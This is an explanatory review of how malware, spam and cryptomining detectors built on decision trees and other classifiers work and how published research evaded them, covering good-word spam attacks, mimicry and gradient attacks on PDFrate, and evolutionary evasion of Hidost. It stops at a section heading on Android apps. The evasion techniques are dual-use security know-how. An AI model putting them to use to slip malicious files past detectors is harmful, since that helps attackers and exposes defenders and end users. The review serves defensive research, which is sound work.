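# Evasion of machine-learning detectors for malware, spam and covert mining, and the robustness of tree ensembles

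## What learned detectors do and what evasion means

A machine-learning detector is a program that learns from labelled examples to classify inputs as malicious or benign. Researchers and security companies have built such detectors for PDF files that carry exploits, for Windows and Android programs, for spam and the links in it, and for web pages that secretly use a visitor's processor to mine cryptocurrency. A learning algorithm, rather than a person, derives the detection rule from the examples, so the detector can catch malicious files created after training, provided they resemble earlier ones in the properties it measures.

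Attackers can exploit that condition by leaving the harmful part of a file alone and changing the measured properties until the file looks benign, which is called evasion. How hard this is depends a good deal on how the detector classifies files.

### From a file to a score

*Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (Maiorca, Biggio and Giacinto, 2018), a survey of the field, describes the four parts of a PDF file. The header line gives the format version. The body holds text, images, fonts and sometimes scripts as numbered objects. The cross-reference table lists where each object is, and the trailer specifies which object the PDF reader should open first. Most malicious PDFs carry JavaScript that exploits a flaw in the reader.

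PDFrate, the detector that Smutz and Stavrou presented in *Malicious PDF Detection using Metadata and Structural Features* (2012), searches a PDF's raw bytes for short patterns and turns the matches into 202 numbers, called features. It does this without rendering the document or running its scripts. The features include the number of "/Font" markers, the number of "/JavaScript" markers, and the number of characters in the field that names the software that produced the file. Some features describe the document inaccurately (a PDF that someone has edited and re-saved can show an inflated object count), but training only requires that the same file always yield the same numbers, and it does.

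In an invented example, a one-page fake invoice has one font marker, two JavaScript markers and an empty producer field. The detector passes these values and the other 199 to 1,000 decision trees, each of which votes "malicious" or "benign". If 870 vote "malicious", the file's score is 0.87. The detector raises an alarm because this score exceeds the threshold the operator chose beforehand, say 0.5.

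Maiorca and colleagues write the same steps as two functions. The first, φ, maps a file z to its list of features x = φ(z). The second, f, maps that list to a score f(x), which the detector compares with the threshold.

### Counting the errors

A detector's accuracy is described by its true positive rate, the share of malicious inputs it flags, and its false positive rate, the share of benign inputs it flags. Smutz and Stavrou tested PDFrate on 5,000 malicious and 5,000 benign files, scoring each file only with trees that had not been trained on it. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector flagged 4,990 malicious files and 4 benign ones, for a true positive rate of 99.8% and a false positive rate of 0.08%. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 caught nine more malicious files but increased the false positives from 4 to 104. At 0.7, the detector produced no false positives but missed 29 malicious files.

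A low false positive rate can mean that many of a detector's alarms are false, because benign files vastly outnumber malicious ones in ordinary traffic. Smutz and Stavrou also ran PDFrate on 100,000 documents, nearly all from about six days of traffic on a university network; 297 were malicious. At the 0.5 threshold it caught all 297 and wrongly flagged 243 of the 99,703 benign documents. That is a false positive rate of only 0.24%, yet 45% of the alarms were false. The true share of false alarms may be somewhat lower, since the labels came mainly from five virus scanners, and a malicious file that all five missed would count as benign.

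### How a decision tree chooses its splits

Each of PDFrate's 1,000 voters is a decision tree. At every internal node, a test called a split compares one feature with a threshold ("fewer than 4 pages?") and sends the file left or right depending on the answer. The file ends at a leaf, which holds the tree's prediction.

*Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) summarises the common method for choosing a tree's splits during training. The algorithm starts with all the training files at the root, tries every feature with every possible threshold, and keeps the split with the largest gain. It then does the same within each of the two resulting groups, and stops when no split gives a gain or the tree reaches a set depth.

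Gain needs a measure of how mixed a group is. A frequent choice is the Gini impurity. If a share p of the group is malicious, then

$$\text{Gini} = 1 - p^2 - (1-p)^2$$

A group with only one kind of file has impurity 0, and an even mixture has 0.5. The gain of a split is the impurity before it minus the average impurity of the two groups after it, weighted by their sizes.

Ten invented files, five malicious (M) and five benign (B), are enough to work this by hand.

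| | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 | M5 | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 | B5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pages | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 30 |
| JavaScript markers | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Before any split, the impurity is 0.5. The first split to consider is "at least one JavaScript marker". It puts M1 to M4 and B4 on one side, and M5 with the four other benign files on the other. Each side has four files of one kind and one of the other, so each has impurity 1 − 0.64 − 0.04 = 0.32. The gain is 0.5 − 0.32 = 0.18.

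The split "fewer than 4 pages" sends all five malicious files and B1 left, with impurity 1 − (5/6)² − (1/6)² = 0.278. The other four files go right, and their impurity is 0 because all are benign. The weighted average impurity is 0.6 × 0.278 = 0.167, so the gain is 0.333. No other threshold on either feature gives a larger gain, so this split goes at the root.

Within the left group, the best next split is on JavaScript, which isolates M1 to M4 and leaves M5 with B1. A third split, on page count, could separate those two, because M5 has three pages and B1 has two. The tree would then classify all ten files correctly, but its last rule, that the longer of two short files without JavaScript is malicious, reflects a coincidence in the sample and would probably fail on new files.

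### Forests and boosted trees

Combining many trees reduces the damage from accidents of this kind. Chen and colleagues write the output of such a tree ensemble as

$$\hat{y} = a \sum_{t=1}^{K} f_t(x)$$

where K is the number of trees, f_t(x) is the prediction of tree t for the input x, and a is a constant. In a random forest a = 1/K, so the output is an average. Gradient-boosted trees use a = 1, so the output is a sum.

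A random forest grows its trees independently. Each tree trains on a random sample of the files and uses only a random subset of the features at each node (43 of 202 in PDFrate). The trees therefore make different mistakes, and averaging their outputs cancels many of them.

Boosting grows the trees in sequence, and each new tree corrects the sum of the ones before it. XGBoost, a widely used boosting library, starts by calculating two numbers for every training file i. The first, g, is the slope of the loss (the penalty for a wrong prediction) at the current score, and the second, h, is the rate at which that slope changes. Write G and H for the sums of g and h over a group of files, with L and R for the left and right groups. The gain of a split is then

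$$\text{Gain} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{G_L^2}{H_L+\lambda} + \frac{G_R^2}{H_R+\lambda} - \frac{(G_L+G_R)^2}{H_L+H_R+\lambda}\right] - \gamma$$

The constants λ and γ penalise complicated trees.

The ten files illustrate the correction. With the usual logistic loss, g = p − y and h = p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability that a file is malicious and y is its true label (1 for malicious, 0 for benign). Before the first tree, p is 0.5 for every file, so g is −0.5 for each malicious file and +0.5 for each benign one, and h is 0.25 for all of them. For the split "fewer than 4 pages", G is −2 on the left and +2 on the right. With λ = 1 and γ = 0, the gain is ½(4/2.5 + 4/2) = 1.8, compared with 1.0 for the JavaScript split, so the tree again splits on page count.

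Each leaf then receives the value −G/(H + λ), which is +0.8 on the left and −1.0 on the right. A score of +0.8 corresponds to a probability of 0.69, so g shrinks in magnitude to −0.31 for the five malicious files on the left. For B1, the harmless two-page file in the same leaf, g grows to +0.69. This is more than twice the magnitude of any other file's g, so B1 has the most influence on the choice of the second tree. Boosting concentrates in this way on the files that the sum of the trees so far gets wrong.

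### Evasion, poisoning and what the attacker knows

Evasion means changing a malicious input after the detector has been trained, so that the detector labels it benign but the input still does its harm. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) points out, for example, that pasting pages from a harmless document into a malicious PDF can raise PDFrate's page count to the largest integer available. The attacker has to deliver a working file, so feature values that would fool the detector are useful only if some real PDF produces them.

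Poisoning happens earlier than evasion, when the attacker corrupts the training data so that the detector learns the wrong rule. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an adversary who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the SpamBayes spam filter useless. The adversary could also target the attack to stop a victim from receiving particular legitimate emails. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute, treats evasion and poisoning separately. The two can overlap in practice, because a detector that retrains on data collected in operation gives the attacker some influence over its next training set.

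Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the training data, the features and the complete trained model. Maiorca and colleagues concede that this may rarely happen in practice, but they value it as a worst case that bounds the damage less informed attackers can do. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe the detector's outputs, which may be labels alone or full scores. Even so, anyone attacking a PDF detector can guess that it was trained on malicious and benign PDFs, and has some idea of which changes might matter. A grey-box attacker falls between the two, knowing the features but not the model. Such an attacker can collect similar files, train a substitute detector and develop the evasion against it, hoping that it will also work on the real one.

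### Good words

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), an early study of evasion, described detection as a game between a classifier and an adversary, each with costs and payoffs, and tested the idea on spam filters. Spammers had already learned to pad their messages with innocent words. The paper assumed untampered training data and a white-box adversary, meaning one that knew every parameter of the filter. The filter was naive Bayes, a standard method at the time, which gives each word a weight and adds up the weights. On a set of 2,412 legitimate and 481 spam messages, it missed 94 of the spam messages when they were unaltered and all 481 when the adversary could add up to 20 words to each.

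Dalvi and colleagues also built a filter to account for this adversary. It missed only 93 of the altered spam messages and blocked no legitimate mail, but they designed it knowing exactly how the adversary would choose its words.

A naive Bayes spam filter weights each word by the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail. If "pills" appears in 20% of spam and 1% of legitimate messages, its weight is ln 20, or 3.0. "Cheap", three times as common in spam, has weight 1.1. A message containing both words scores 4.1, so a filter with a threshold of 1 blocks it. The spammer then appends "agenda", which is ten times as common in legitimate mail (weight −2.3), and "attached", which is six times as common there (−1.8). The total falls to 0 and the message goes through, even though "pills" and "cheap" are still in it and their weights haven't changed.

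*Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) measured how many added words it takes to get spam past a real filter when the attacker cannot see the weights. It tested two filters trained on 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users. One was naive Bayes, and the other was a maximum entropy filter, which also adds up word weights but fits them differently. Adding random dictionary words backfired because so much spam already contained them. Words that were common in ordinary English text and rare in spam worked well, and an attacker could find them without access to the filter.

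Lowd and Meek's attacker could do better with access to the filter. The attacker first found a message that the filter barely classified as spam, then added dictionary words one at a time and noted which ones changed the classification. A longer version of the search ranked the words by the strength of their effect. The table gives the number of added words that let half of the previously blocked spam through.

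| Attack | Words, naive Bayes | Words, maximum entropy | Test messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies only | 112 | 149 | none |
| First good words found | 59 | 20 | 3,083 and 4,262 |
| Best good words found | 29 | 9 | 61,982 and 68,987 |

The maximum entropy filter made fewer errors than the other filter on ordinary mail but was much more vulnerable to an attack with queries, because it gave many more words strongly negative weights. Both filters ran at a false positive rate of 10%, far higher than a mail provider would tolerate, although users' labelling mistakes accounted for part of it. Lowering the rate to 5% in a brief trial made the filters more vulnerable.

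Frequent retraining was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective. The attacks cut the amount of spam blocked by between 63% and almost 100%, and retraining on altered messages restored both filters to about their original level. They acknowledge that this defence works only while the filter retrains faster than spammers find new words.

*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005), a companion paper, dropped the assumption of perfect knowledge from Dalvi's game and assigned a penalty to each unit of change to a feature.

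Attacks similar to the good-word attack still work against malware detectors, and *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) attributes their success to the same cause. Linear models add up feature weights, as does the first layer of a simple neural network, so enough benign content can cancel any amount of malicious evidence.

A decision tree tests features one at a time, so an attacker can sometimes evade it by changing a single feature. In the ten-file example, M1 has one page and two JavaScript markers. Adding three ordinary pages moves it across the root split into the benign leaf, and the tree never tests the JavaScript markers. In a forest or a boosted ensemble, the extra pages affect only the trees that test page count, and the attacker has to change the outputs of enough trees to bring the average or the sum below the threshold.

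## Why security detectors often use decision trees

Researchers have built tree ensembles for many kinds of security data. PDFrate is a random forest, and Chen and colleagues, in their work on cost-aware trees, list other published forests that detect malware distribution, phishing emails and online scams. Boosted trees were the best conventional baseline in *From Flows to Words* (2025), with 95% accuracy on a public dataset of network attacks. *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (2026) describes LightGBM, a boosting library similar to XGBoost, as the reference detector for Windows malware. These are all research systems. Security companies seldom disclose which models they use, so it is hard to tell how common trees are in their products.

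Security detectors often use decision trees, possibly because trees handle mixed features well, train and run quickly, are partly interpretable, and have a form that a solver can check exactly.

### Accuracy on mixed features

Security detectors use features with very different units and scales. For a Windows program, these may include its size in bytes, the number of certificates attached, and whether its author signed the certificate personally. A decision tree can use them without rescaling because each split depends only on which side of a threshold a value falls. If a developer measured file sizes in megabytes instead of bytes, the thresholds would shrink by the same factor and every file would still reach the same leaf. A neural network adds up weighted features, so a feature with values in the millions can outweigh a yes-or-no feature unless the developer rescales them first.

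This makes trees convenient, but not necessarily more accurate. In *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021) trained XGBoost and a neural network on three security tasks, without protecting either model against evasion.

| Task | Test inputs | XGBoost, true / false positive rate | Neural network, true / false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
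| Spam accounts | 4,000 | 87.0% / 2.3% | 86.4% / 2.5% |
| Spam links | 63,401 | 99.0% / 1.5% | 98.8% / 2.9% |
| Mining pages | 1,200 | 100% / 0.3% | 100% / 0.2% |

Two of the three gaps between XGBoost and the neural network are tiny. On spam accounts, XGBoost made about 16 fewer errors in 4,000, which a different random split of the data could plausibly reverse. On mining pages, the neural network made about one fewer error. The gap on spam links is larger. There the neural network made roughly 500 more errors overall and wrongly flagged almost twice the share of harmless links. Both models were small, with at most ten trees in XGBoost and two layers of 200 to 500 units in the neural network, so we can't tell from the table which kind would do better with more effort.

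### Windows malware and the EMBER datasets

Hyrum Anderson and Phil Roth released *EMBER* (2018) because malware researchers lacked a large public dataset with both malicious and benign files. It contains features from 1.1 million Windows programs, 900,000 for training (a third of them unlabelled) and 200,000 for testing. As a demonstration, they showed that LightGBM at its default settings did better than MalConv, a neural network that works on a program's raw bytes rather than hand-designed features.

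That result is old and concerned one early network. *A First Look at System One Decision Models* cites newer language models, pretrained on the bytes and code of about 800,000 Windows programs, that reached a ROC AUC of up to 0.996. ROC AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious file scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) report the same figure in *EMBER2024* for LightGBM on EMBER's second edition, but the two results come from different files, so they don't show which model is better.

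EMBER2024, the successor to those datasets, covers 3.2 million files that first appeared on VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024. VirusTotal scans files with about 70 antivirus products. The dataset includes Windows, Linux and Android programs and PDFs. Joyce and colleagues labelled a file malicious if at least five unrelated products flagged it, and benign if no product flagged it in a scan at least 30 days after it first appeared. They trained LightGBM on the first 52 weeks of files and tested it on the next 12, where it caught 94.48% of the malicious files at a false positive rate of 1%.

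Joyce and colleagues also set aside 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product had missed at first. When these replaced the ordinary malware in the test, the ROC AUC of the detector trained on PDFs fell from 0.991 to 0.907. It gave a harmless PDF a higher malware score than a malicious one in about one pair in 11, up from one in 110. They tested only LightGBM, without tuning it, so a neural network might have done better or worse on the same files.

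Training data can also matter a good deal. In *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection* (2026), boosted trees were the most reliable of the tree models tested on EMBER features. They did much worse on ERMDS, a separate malware collection, when they had not been trained on it. Adding ERMDS to the training data hurt their results on a third collection.

### Newer neural networks and pretrained models

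Trees have lost most of their lead in accuracy on tabular data in general. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) compared 16 models on 51 datasets chosen by hand from 1,053. With ordinary tuning, CatBoost, a tree-boosting library, came first. When they combined many tuned versions of each model, the top three were two neural networks, TabM and RealMLP, and LightGBM, another tree-boosting library.

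On tables with up to 10,000 training rows, TabPFNv2 clearly performed best. Its developers pretrained it once on a large number of artificial tables. To classify a row in a new table, it processes that row together with the labelled ones and predicts the label without further training. Some of TabArena's creators also develop TabPFNv2 or RealMLP, which is a reason to seek independent confirmation.

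*OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared three boosting libraries, three kinds of neural network and TabPFN on 1,815 tables, all at standard settings, taking the best result from each family. No family was clearly ahead, with boosted trees winning on 31.6% of the tables, neural networks on 33.9% and TabPFN on 34.5%. Trees tended to win where the features were more skewed, with a few values far from the rest.

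I doubt the draw carries over neatly to security data.

Jiang and colleagues clipped extreme values and rescaled the numeric features before training any model, which removes a difficulty that trees handle well. They also dropped tables that were easy for all their trial models. By the same measure, all three security tasks were easy for both models in the 2021 comparison.

The strongest claim for pretrained models is in *TabPFN-3* (2026), from Prior Labs, a company that sells one. The paper reports that the model beat boosted trees on tables of up to a million rows and 200 features, even after the trees were tuned for eight hours. Tests by others had mixed results. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), TabPFN-3 beat CatBoost on 13 of 14 tables of loan defaults. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), XGBoost was ahead on two large sets of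 hospital records (0.819 against 0.792 on one of them) but behind on smaller sets about diabetes and heart disease.

The largest malware tables are bigger than those covered by all three benchmarks. EMBER2024 has 2.6 million training rows and 2,568 features. TabArena covered up to 250,000 training rows, and OmniTabBench up to 2 million rows and 2,000 features, while Prior Labs validated TabPFN-3 on at most a million rows. The PDF part of EMBER2024, with 52,000 training files and 696 usable features, would fit within TabPFN-3's limits, so a direct comparison on malicious PDFs is feasible.

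TabArena also left out data that change over time, as malware does. Pretrained models are vulnerable to such change too. In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), every pretrained model tested did worse when the test data differed systematically from the training data. Trees are no longer the obvious choice on accuracy alone for a small table, but it is not yet known whether the same is true for a detector trained on millions of programs.

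### Training time and hardware

The stronger argument for trees is their speed. Chen, Liao and colleagues trained their unprotected XGBoost models in about a minute. In *Memory-Based Malware Detection under Limited Data Conditions* (2026), XGBoost took 0.33 seconds to train on 1,250 samples and classify the test files into three classes, while TabPFN took 4.17 seconds. With 15 classes, XGBoost took 1.35 seconds and TabPFN took 67 seconds, though the paper attributes much of that gap to an unfinished extension of TabPFN.

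Classifying a file with a tree ensemble takes little computation. The EMBER2024 detector has 500 trees with up to 64 leaves each, so it needs a few thousand comparisons and 500 additions per file, which an ordinary processor does easily. Tree models can also be small. The LightGBM botnet detector in *Leveraging Machine Learning for Botnet Attack Detection in Edge-Computing Assisted IoT Networks* (2025) occupied 541 KB and reached 98.7% accuracy, compared with 99.1% for a neural network.

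TabPFN-3 takes 0.1 to 3 milliseconds per row on a data-centre graphics processor when it handles rows in batches of 100. For customers without that hardware, Prior Labs offers to convert the model into a tree ensemble or a small neural network that runs on an ordinary processor in under a millisecond and keeps most of the accuracy. A detector could therefore get its accuracy from a pretrained model and still run as a tree ensemble.

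Erickson and colleagues suspect that boosted trees are popular partly because their software is better written and maintained than most deep-learning code for tabular data.

### Readable rules and feature importances

An analyst can read a single small tree from root to leaf and see why it flagged a file. An ensemble is much harder to interpret. The EMBER2024 detector's 500 trees have up to 32,000 leaves in total, which is too many rules for anyone to read.

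Analysts often fall back on feature importances. A common version adds up the gain from every split on a feature, weighting each split by the share of training files that reach it. In the full tree for the ten invented files, page count scores 0.43 and JavaScript only 0.07, although a single split on JavaScript would classify eight of the ten files correctly. Page count scores higher because the algorithm happened to split on it first, so an analyst who relied on these scores alone would underrate JavaScript.

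Shapley values can explain the predictions of any model, not just trees, by dividing each prediction among the features that contributed to it. Prior Labs reports that computing them for TabPFN-3 takes about a second per row on a table with 200,000 training rows and 500 features.

### Constraints and exact checks

XGBoost has a built-in option for monotone constraints, which let a developer require that the score never fall as a chosen feature rises. The training algorithm then rejects any split that would break this rule. This is useful where attackers can easily add content but not remove it. Neural networks need a special design to meet the same requirement, such as one that uses only non-negative weights.

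Trees differ from neural networks most in how well they suit exact checking. The thresholds in a tree ensemble cut the feature space into boxes, and the score is constant inside each box. The tree for the ten files distinguishes three ranges of page count (up to two, exactly three, and four or more) and two of JavaScript markers (none or at least one), so six checks cover every possible PDF. A real ensemble has far too many boxes to list, but a solver can still analyze all of them at once.

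Chen, Liao and colleagues used a solver to test their mining-page detectors. They asked whether an attacker could take a page flagged with at least 98% confidence and make it pass as benign by changing one easily altered feature, the use of a listed hash function. The solver proved this impossible for XGBoost. For the neural network, they could only search for a successful attack, and their failure to find one did not prove that none existed.

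### Models without gradients

Some people have also believed that trees are hard to attack. Many attacks on neural networks use the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as each feature changes, to find the direction that lowers the score fastest. A tree ensemble's score is constant inside each of its boxes, so the gradient there is zero and the attacker can't use it to find a direction.

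Attackers can do without gradients, however. Lowd and Meek's spammer needed only to send messages and note which ones got through. Chen and colleagues describe two later attacks that work on trees. One, by Cheng and colleagues, uses only the detector's outputs to estimate how far an input must move in a given direction to be misclassified, then searches for a direction in which that distance is shorter. The other, by Papernot and colleagues, starts from the leaf that an input reaches and looks for a nearby leaf with a different label. A white-box attacker can also use a solver to find the exact smallest change that evades detection. This is possible because a tree ensemble divides the input space into boxes and gives every input in a box the same output, which also lets a defender check the ensemble's robustness.

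## How PDF malware and malicious programs evade detection

An attacker who knows that a detector counts pages must produce a PDF that has more pages and still infects the computer that opens it. Researchers therefore distinguish between the feature space, which contains the numbers a detector computes from each file, and the problem space, which contains the files themselves. A number in the feature space is easy to change, but making the corresponding change to a real file may break the file, alter many other features, or be impossible.

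An attack that succeeds in the feature space can fail on real files. Smutz and Stavrou simulated an attack on PDFrate by changing the feature values of malicious files without changing the files themselves. They replaced the values of the six most important features with random values typical of benign files, and the detector's accuracy dropped sharply. In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, Šrndić and Laskov tried the same attack on real PDFs, using the ten most important features, and it hardly worked. They could control only five of the ten, and changing those unintentionally altered other features.

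### What a real evasion requires

In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) set out four conditions that an evasive file, program or other object must meet. One is that the attacker must be able to make the change automatically. When changing a program, attackers often add code but remove none, because the malware may depend on the existing code. Another is that the changed object must behave as before. No general method can decide whether two programs do the same thing, so in practice the attacker runs the original and changed versions through a set of tests and compares the results.

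The other two conditions are that the object should look plausible to an analyst who inspects it, and that the change must survive preprocessing, which is any cleaning the defender does before measuring the features. For example, a defender might delete code that never runs, which would also remove the benign features that came with it.

Meeting these conditions usually changes features that the attacker wanted to leave alone, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. For example, suppose a hypothetical detector adds up feature weights and flags any app scoring above 0. A malicious app scores 1.0, and the attacker wants to add a harmless map screen with a weight of −1.2, which would lower the score to −0.2. But the screen requires permission to read the phone's location, which adds 0.5, so the finished app scores 0.3 and the detector still flags it.

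In the notation used earlier, a file z has features x = φ(z) and score f(x). The attacker looks for a series of changes T to the file that makes the score as low as possible:

$$f(\varphi(T(z))) = f(x + \delta + \eta)$$

Here δ represents the intended change in the features and η represents the side effects. The attacker usually can't calculate η in advance, because the same addition can have different side effects in different files. Some attacks use the gradient of the score to choose promising changes and then check the finished file. Others change files more or less at random and keep the versions that score lower.

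Pierazzi and colleagues also prove that a real evasion can exist only if the feature space contains one that respects the limits on what the attacker can change. The converse holds if the attacker can produce every permitted combination of feature values exactly, which is possible with the pixels of an image but rarely with a program. An exhaustive check of the feature space can therefore flag evasions that no real file could carry out, but it will not miss a real one, provided the assumed limits are at least as loose as the attacker's actual ones.

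### PDFrate and Hidost

Most published attacks on PDF detectors target PDFrate, Hidost or both. PDFrate is a random forest that caught 99.8% of malicious files in its developers' own test. It was unusually easy to study because its developers had documented 135 of its 202 features and identified the training files, and they ran a public website that returned an exact score for any PDF.

Hidost, also by Šrndić and Laskov, uses the logical structure of a PDF instead of patterns in its bytes. The numbered objects in a PDF refer to one another, and following these references from the root object produces a tree. For instance, the list of pages is at the path /Root/Pages, and instructions that run when the document opens are under /Root/OpenAction. Hidost records whether each path is present (1) or absent (0). Its developers found over 9 million different paths in 658,763 PDFs and kept the 6,087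 that occurred in at least 1,000 files.

Hidost's classifier is a support vector machine (SVM) that separates malicious PDFs from benign ones with a curved boundary, chosen to leave the widest possible margin on either side. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* reports an original accuracy of 99.8% and a false positive rate below 0.06%, both for the SVM and for a version that used a decision tree.

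Hidost records only whether a path is present, not how often it occurs, which limits the effect of padding. In the data used for *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, an attacker inserting content under the page list could change at most 1,195 features. Hidost's developers thought their detector was very hard to evade. When they tested it against what they considered the strongest conceivable imitation of benign files, the number of malicious files it missed rose only from 28 to 30 out of 5,000. However, they ran this test in the feature space and assumed that an attacker could only add content.

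### Adding content that PDF readers ignore

In 2014, Šrndić and Laskov attacked the detector on the PDFrate website. They took 100 malicious files from its training data, 97 of which scored 100%. Without changing the malicious content, they added content to a part of each file that PDF readers skip but PDFrate scans. This let them set 35 features more or less freely and increase another 33, together about a third of the total.

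One version of the attack, mimicry, copied as many feature values as possible from a benign file. Šrndić and Laskov tried 30 benign files for each malicious one and submitted only the result that did best against a detector on their own computer. The other version used gradient descent. PDFrate's random forest has no useful gradient, so they trained an SVM as a substitute and changed each file's features to lower its SVM score while keeping them close to those of real benign files.

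Knowing PDFrate's features was enough to evade it. With no access to the training data and a different kind of classifier as the substitute, the gradient attack cut the median score from 100% to about 33%. An attacker who also had the training data and knew that PDFrate was a random forest could reduce the median to 28% by mimicry. Šrndić and Laskov tested six combinations of method and knowledge, and in five of them at least three-quarters of the files scored below 50%. Evasion did not require an accurate substitute, as the one trained without PDFrate's data correctly classified only 61% of the files PDFrate had learned from.

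The attack worked despite large side effects. For one malicious file, the gradient method's targets included a size of −426,760 bytes and an author's name that was zero characters long but contained 11 characters. The file grew from 2,726 to 26,782 bytes and ended up with an 11-character author's name. It also appeared to contain 86 fonts, where the original had none. The target for JavaScript markers was zero, but the original three remained because the attack could not remove anything. Across all 100 files, the attacks changed roughly as many features by accident as on purpose.

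Šrndić and Laskov checked the finished files with Wepawet, an online analysis service, and found every exploit intact. Wepawet looks for malicious payloads but doesn't confirm that a real PDF reader executes them, so this is weaker evidence than running the files. But two PDF readers ignored the added content as intended, so the exploits probably still worked.

The attack is much less effective against preprocessing. Šrndić and Laskov concede that the additions are trivial to detect for anyone who knows what to look for. A detector that read a PDF the way a PDF reader does would never measure them. The result therefore depends partly on PDFrate's scanning of raw bytes, and would not necessarily carry over to a random forest with better-extracted features.

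### Hiding a payload in a benign file

In reverse mimicry, which Maiorca, Corona and Giacinto introduced in 2013, the attacker starts with a benign PDF and inserts a malicious payload into it. The document keeps its ordinary pages, fonts and metadata, so most features keep their benign values. The tree for the ten invented files would miss a malicious script hidden in a 30-page document, just as it missed M1 with its added pages.

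Cleaning the file is less likely to help against reverse mimicry than against added padding, because the benign pages are a real part of the document and the PDF reader must be able to reach the payload for it to run.

There is less evidence for reverse mimicry than for the other PDF attacks. Šrndić and Laskov describe the experiment in which it evaded PDFrate as small-scale. Xu, Qi and Evans (2016), in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, say that the attacker had to build the files by hand and that the method worked only with simple payloads.

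### Evolving evasive PDFs

Xu and colleagues built an automatic attack that required no knowledge of the detector's internal workings. The attacker could submit files and see their scores, and had only a rough idea of the kind of features involved. The attack used genetic programming, a search method modelled on evolution. The program made many copies of a malicious PDF and randomly deleted, inserted or replaced objects in each, taking new objects from three benign PDFs. It kept the copies with the lowest scores, changed them again, and repeated this until one passed as benign.

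Random changes often break an exploit, so the program also had to check that each copy was still malicious. It opened the copies in a sandbox, an isolated virtual machine with a PDF reader installed, and compared the web addresses they tried to contact with the ones the original tried to contact. If a copy no longer behaved like the original, the program replaced it with the original or with one of the best copies so far. This check let Xu and colleagues delete content as well as add it. Earlier studies had generally assumed that deleting content was too risky for an attacker.

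The search succeeded against both PDFrate and Hidost for all 500 malicious files. On one desktop computer, it took an average of 16 minutes per file for PDFrate and 5 minutes for Hidost, with most of that time spent in the sandbox. The test used a close copy of PDFrate with the 135 documented features.

The 500 files were left after filtering an archive of 10,980. Most of the others were dropped because they showed no network activity in the sandbox. This is a limitation of the experiment and doesn't show that they would have been harder to disguise. The 500 files were not very varied, since each exploited one of two flaws in Adobe's reader, dating from 2007 and 2009.

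Before attempting any evasion, Xu and colleagues looked for malicious files that both detectors caught. Of 1,384 candidates, PDFrate caught 1,378, but Hidost, which had a reported accuracy of 99.8%, caught only 502 and missed almost two-thirds. PDFrate had trained on files from the same archive, which may explain much of the difference.

Inserting a single page got 155 of the 500 files past PDFrate. In one file, adding several benign pages lowered the score from 0.998 to 0.43, and the feature that mattered most was the number of fonts. Malicious PDFs seldom contain any text, so PDFrate had learned to treat a PDF without fonts as suspicious. An attacker can easily add fonts without breaking the exploit.

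Evading Hidost took more coordinated changes. Each single deletion worked for only one or two files, while a series of 85 changes worked for 198. Much of that series was redundant, since it altered only 23 of Hidost's features. The search produced 2,859 files that evaded Hidost, of which 761 had only gained features, 21 had only lost features, and the rest had done both. The 761 files contradict the developers' claim that additions could not defeat Hidost.

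Xu and colleagues then tested the files that had evaded one detector against the other. For 388 of the 500 original files, a version that evaded Hidost also evaded PDFrate, but versions that evaded PDFrate also evaded Hidost for only two. Altering a PDF's tree also changes the counts and positions that PDFrate measures, whereas the changes that fooled PDFrate had little effect on the paths that Hidost records. An attacker with access only to Hidost could therefore evade PDFrate most of the time.

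This result weakens one obvious defence, hiding the scores. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their search depends on exact scores and might fail without them. But an attacker could still practise on a different detector. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* also describes a later search, by Dang and colleagues, that needed only the labels "malicious" and "benign".

Pierazzi and colleagues consider the attack fragile because it relies on the font count, which they regard as a spurious feature that a defender could remove once someone had pointed it out. Xu and colleagues agree that such features should be removed, but they suspect that nearly all the features of both detectors have the same weakness. They argue that a robust detector would need features tied to what a file does. I find their view more convincing because their search also found working changes for Hidost, whose features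 have little in common with PDFrate's.

### Early attacks on Windows programs

Attackers can alter Windows programs in similar ways, because parts of the file can change without affecting the code that runs. *Learning to Look Benign* (Dautartas, Kurasova and colleagues, 2026) reviews several such attacks. One appended bytes to the end of a program to mislead MalConv, a neural network that reads raw bytes. Another, GAMMA, inserted benign content into unused regions of the file and was designed to keep the additions small.

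Gym-Malware used reinforcement learning (trial-and-error learning from rewards) to choose changes to the headers and sections of real Windows malware. The changes were meant to keep the malware working. MalGAN trained one neural network to fool another, but it worked only in the feature space and did not show that a real program could be changed to match. More recent methods combine such networks with large language models.

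Attacks on real programs can still leave traces. Rosenberg and colleagues added Windows function calls that had no effect, to make the sequence of calls look more benign to a detector that monitors it. Pierazzi and colleagues object that a defender could filter out these calls, and that the method of inserting them is itself a known sign of malware.

### Transplanting benign code into Android apps

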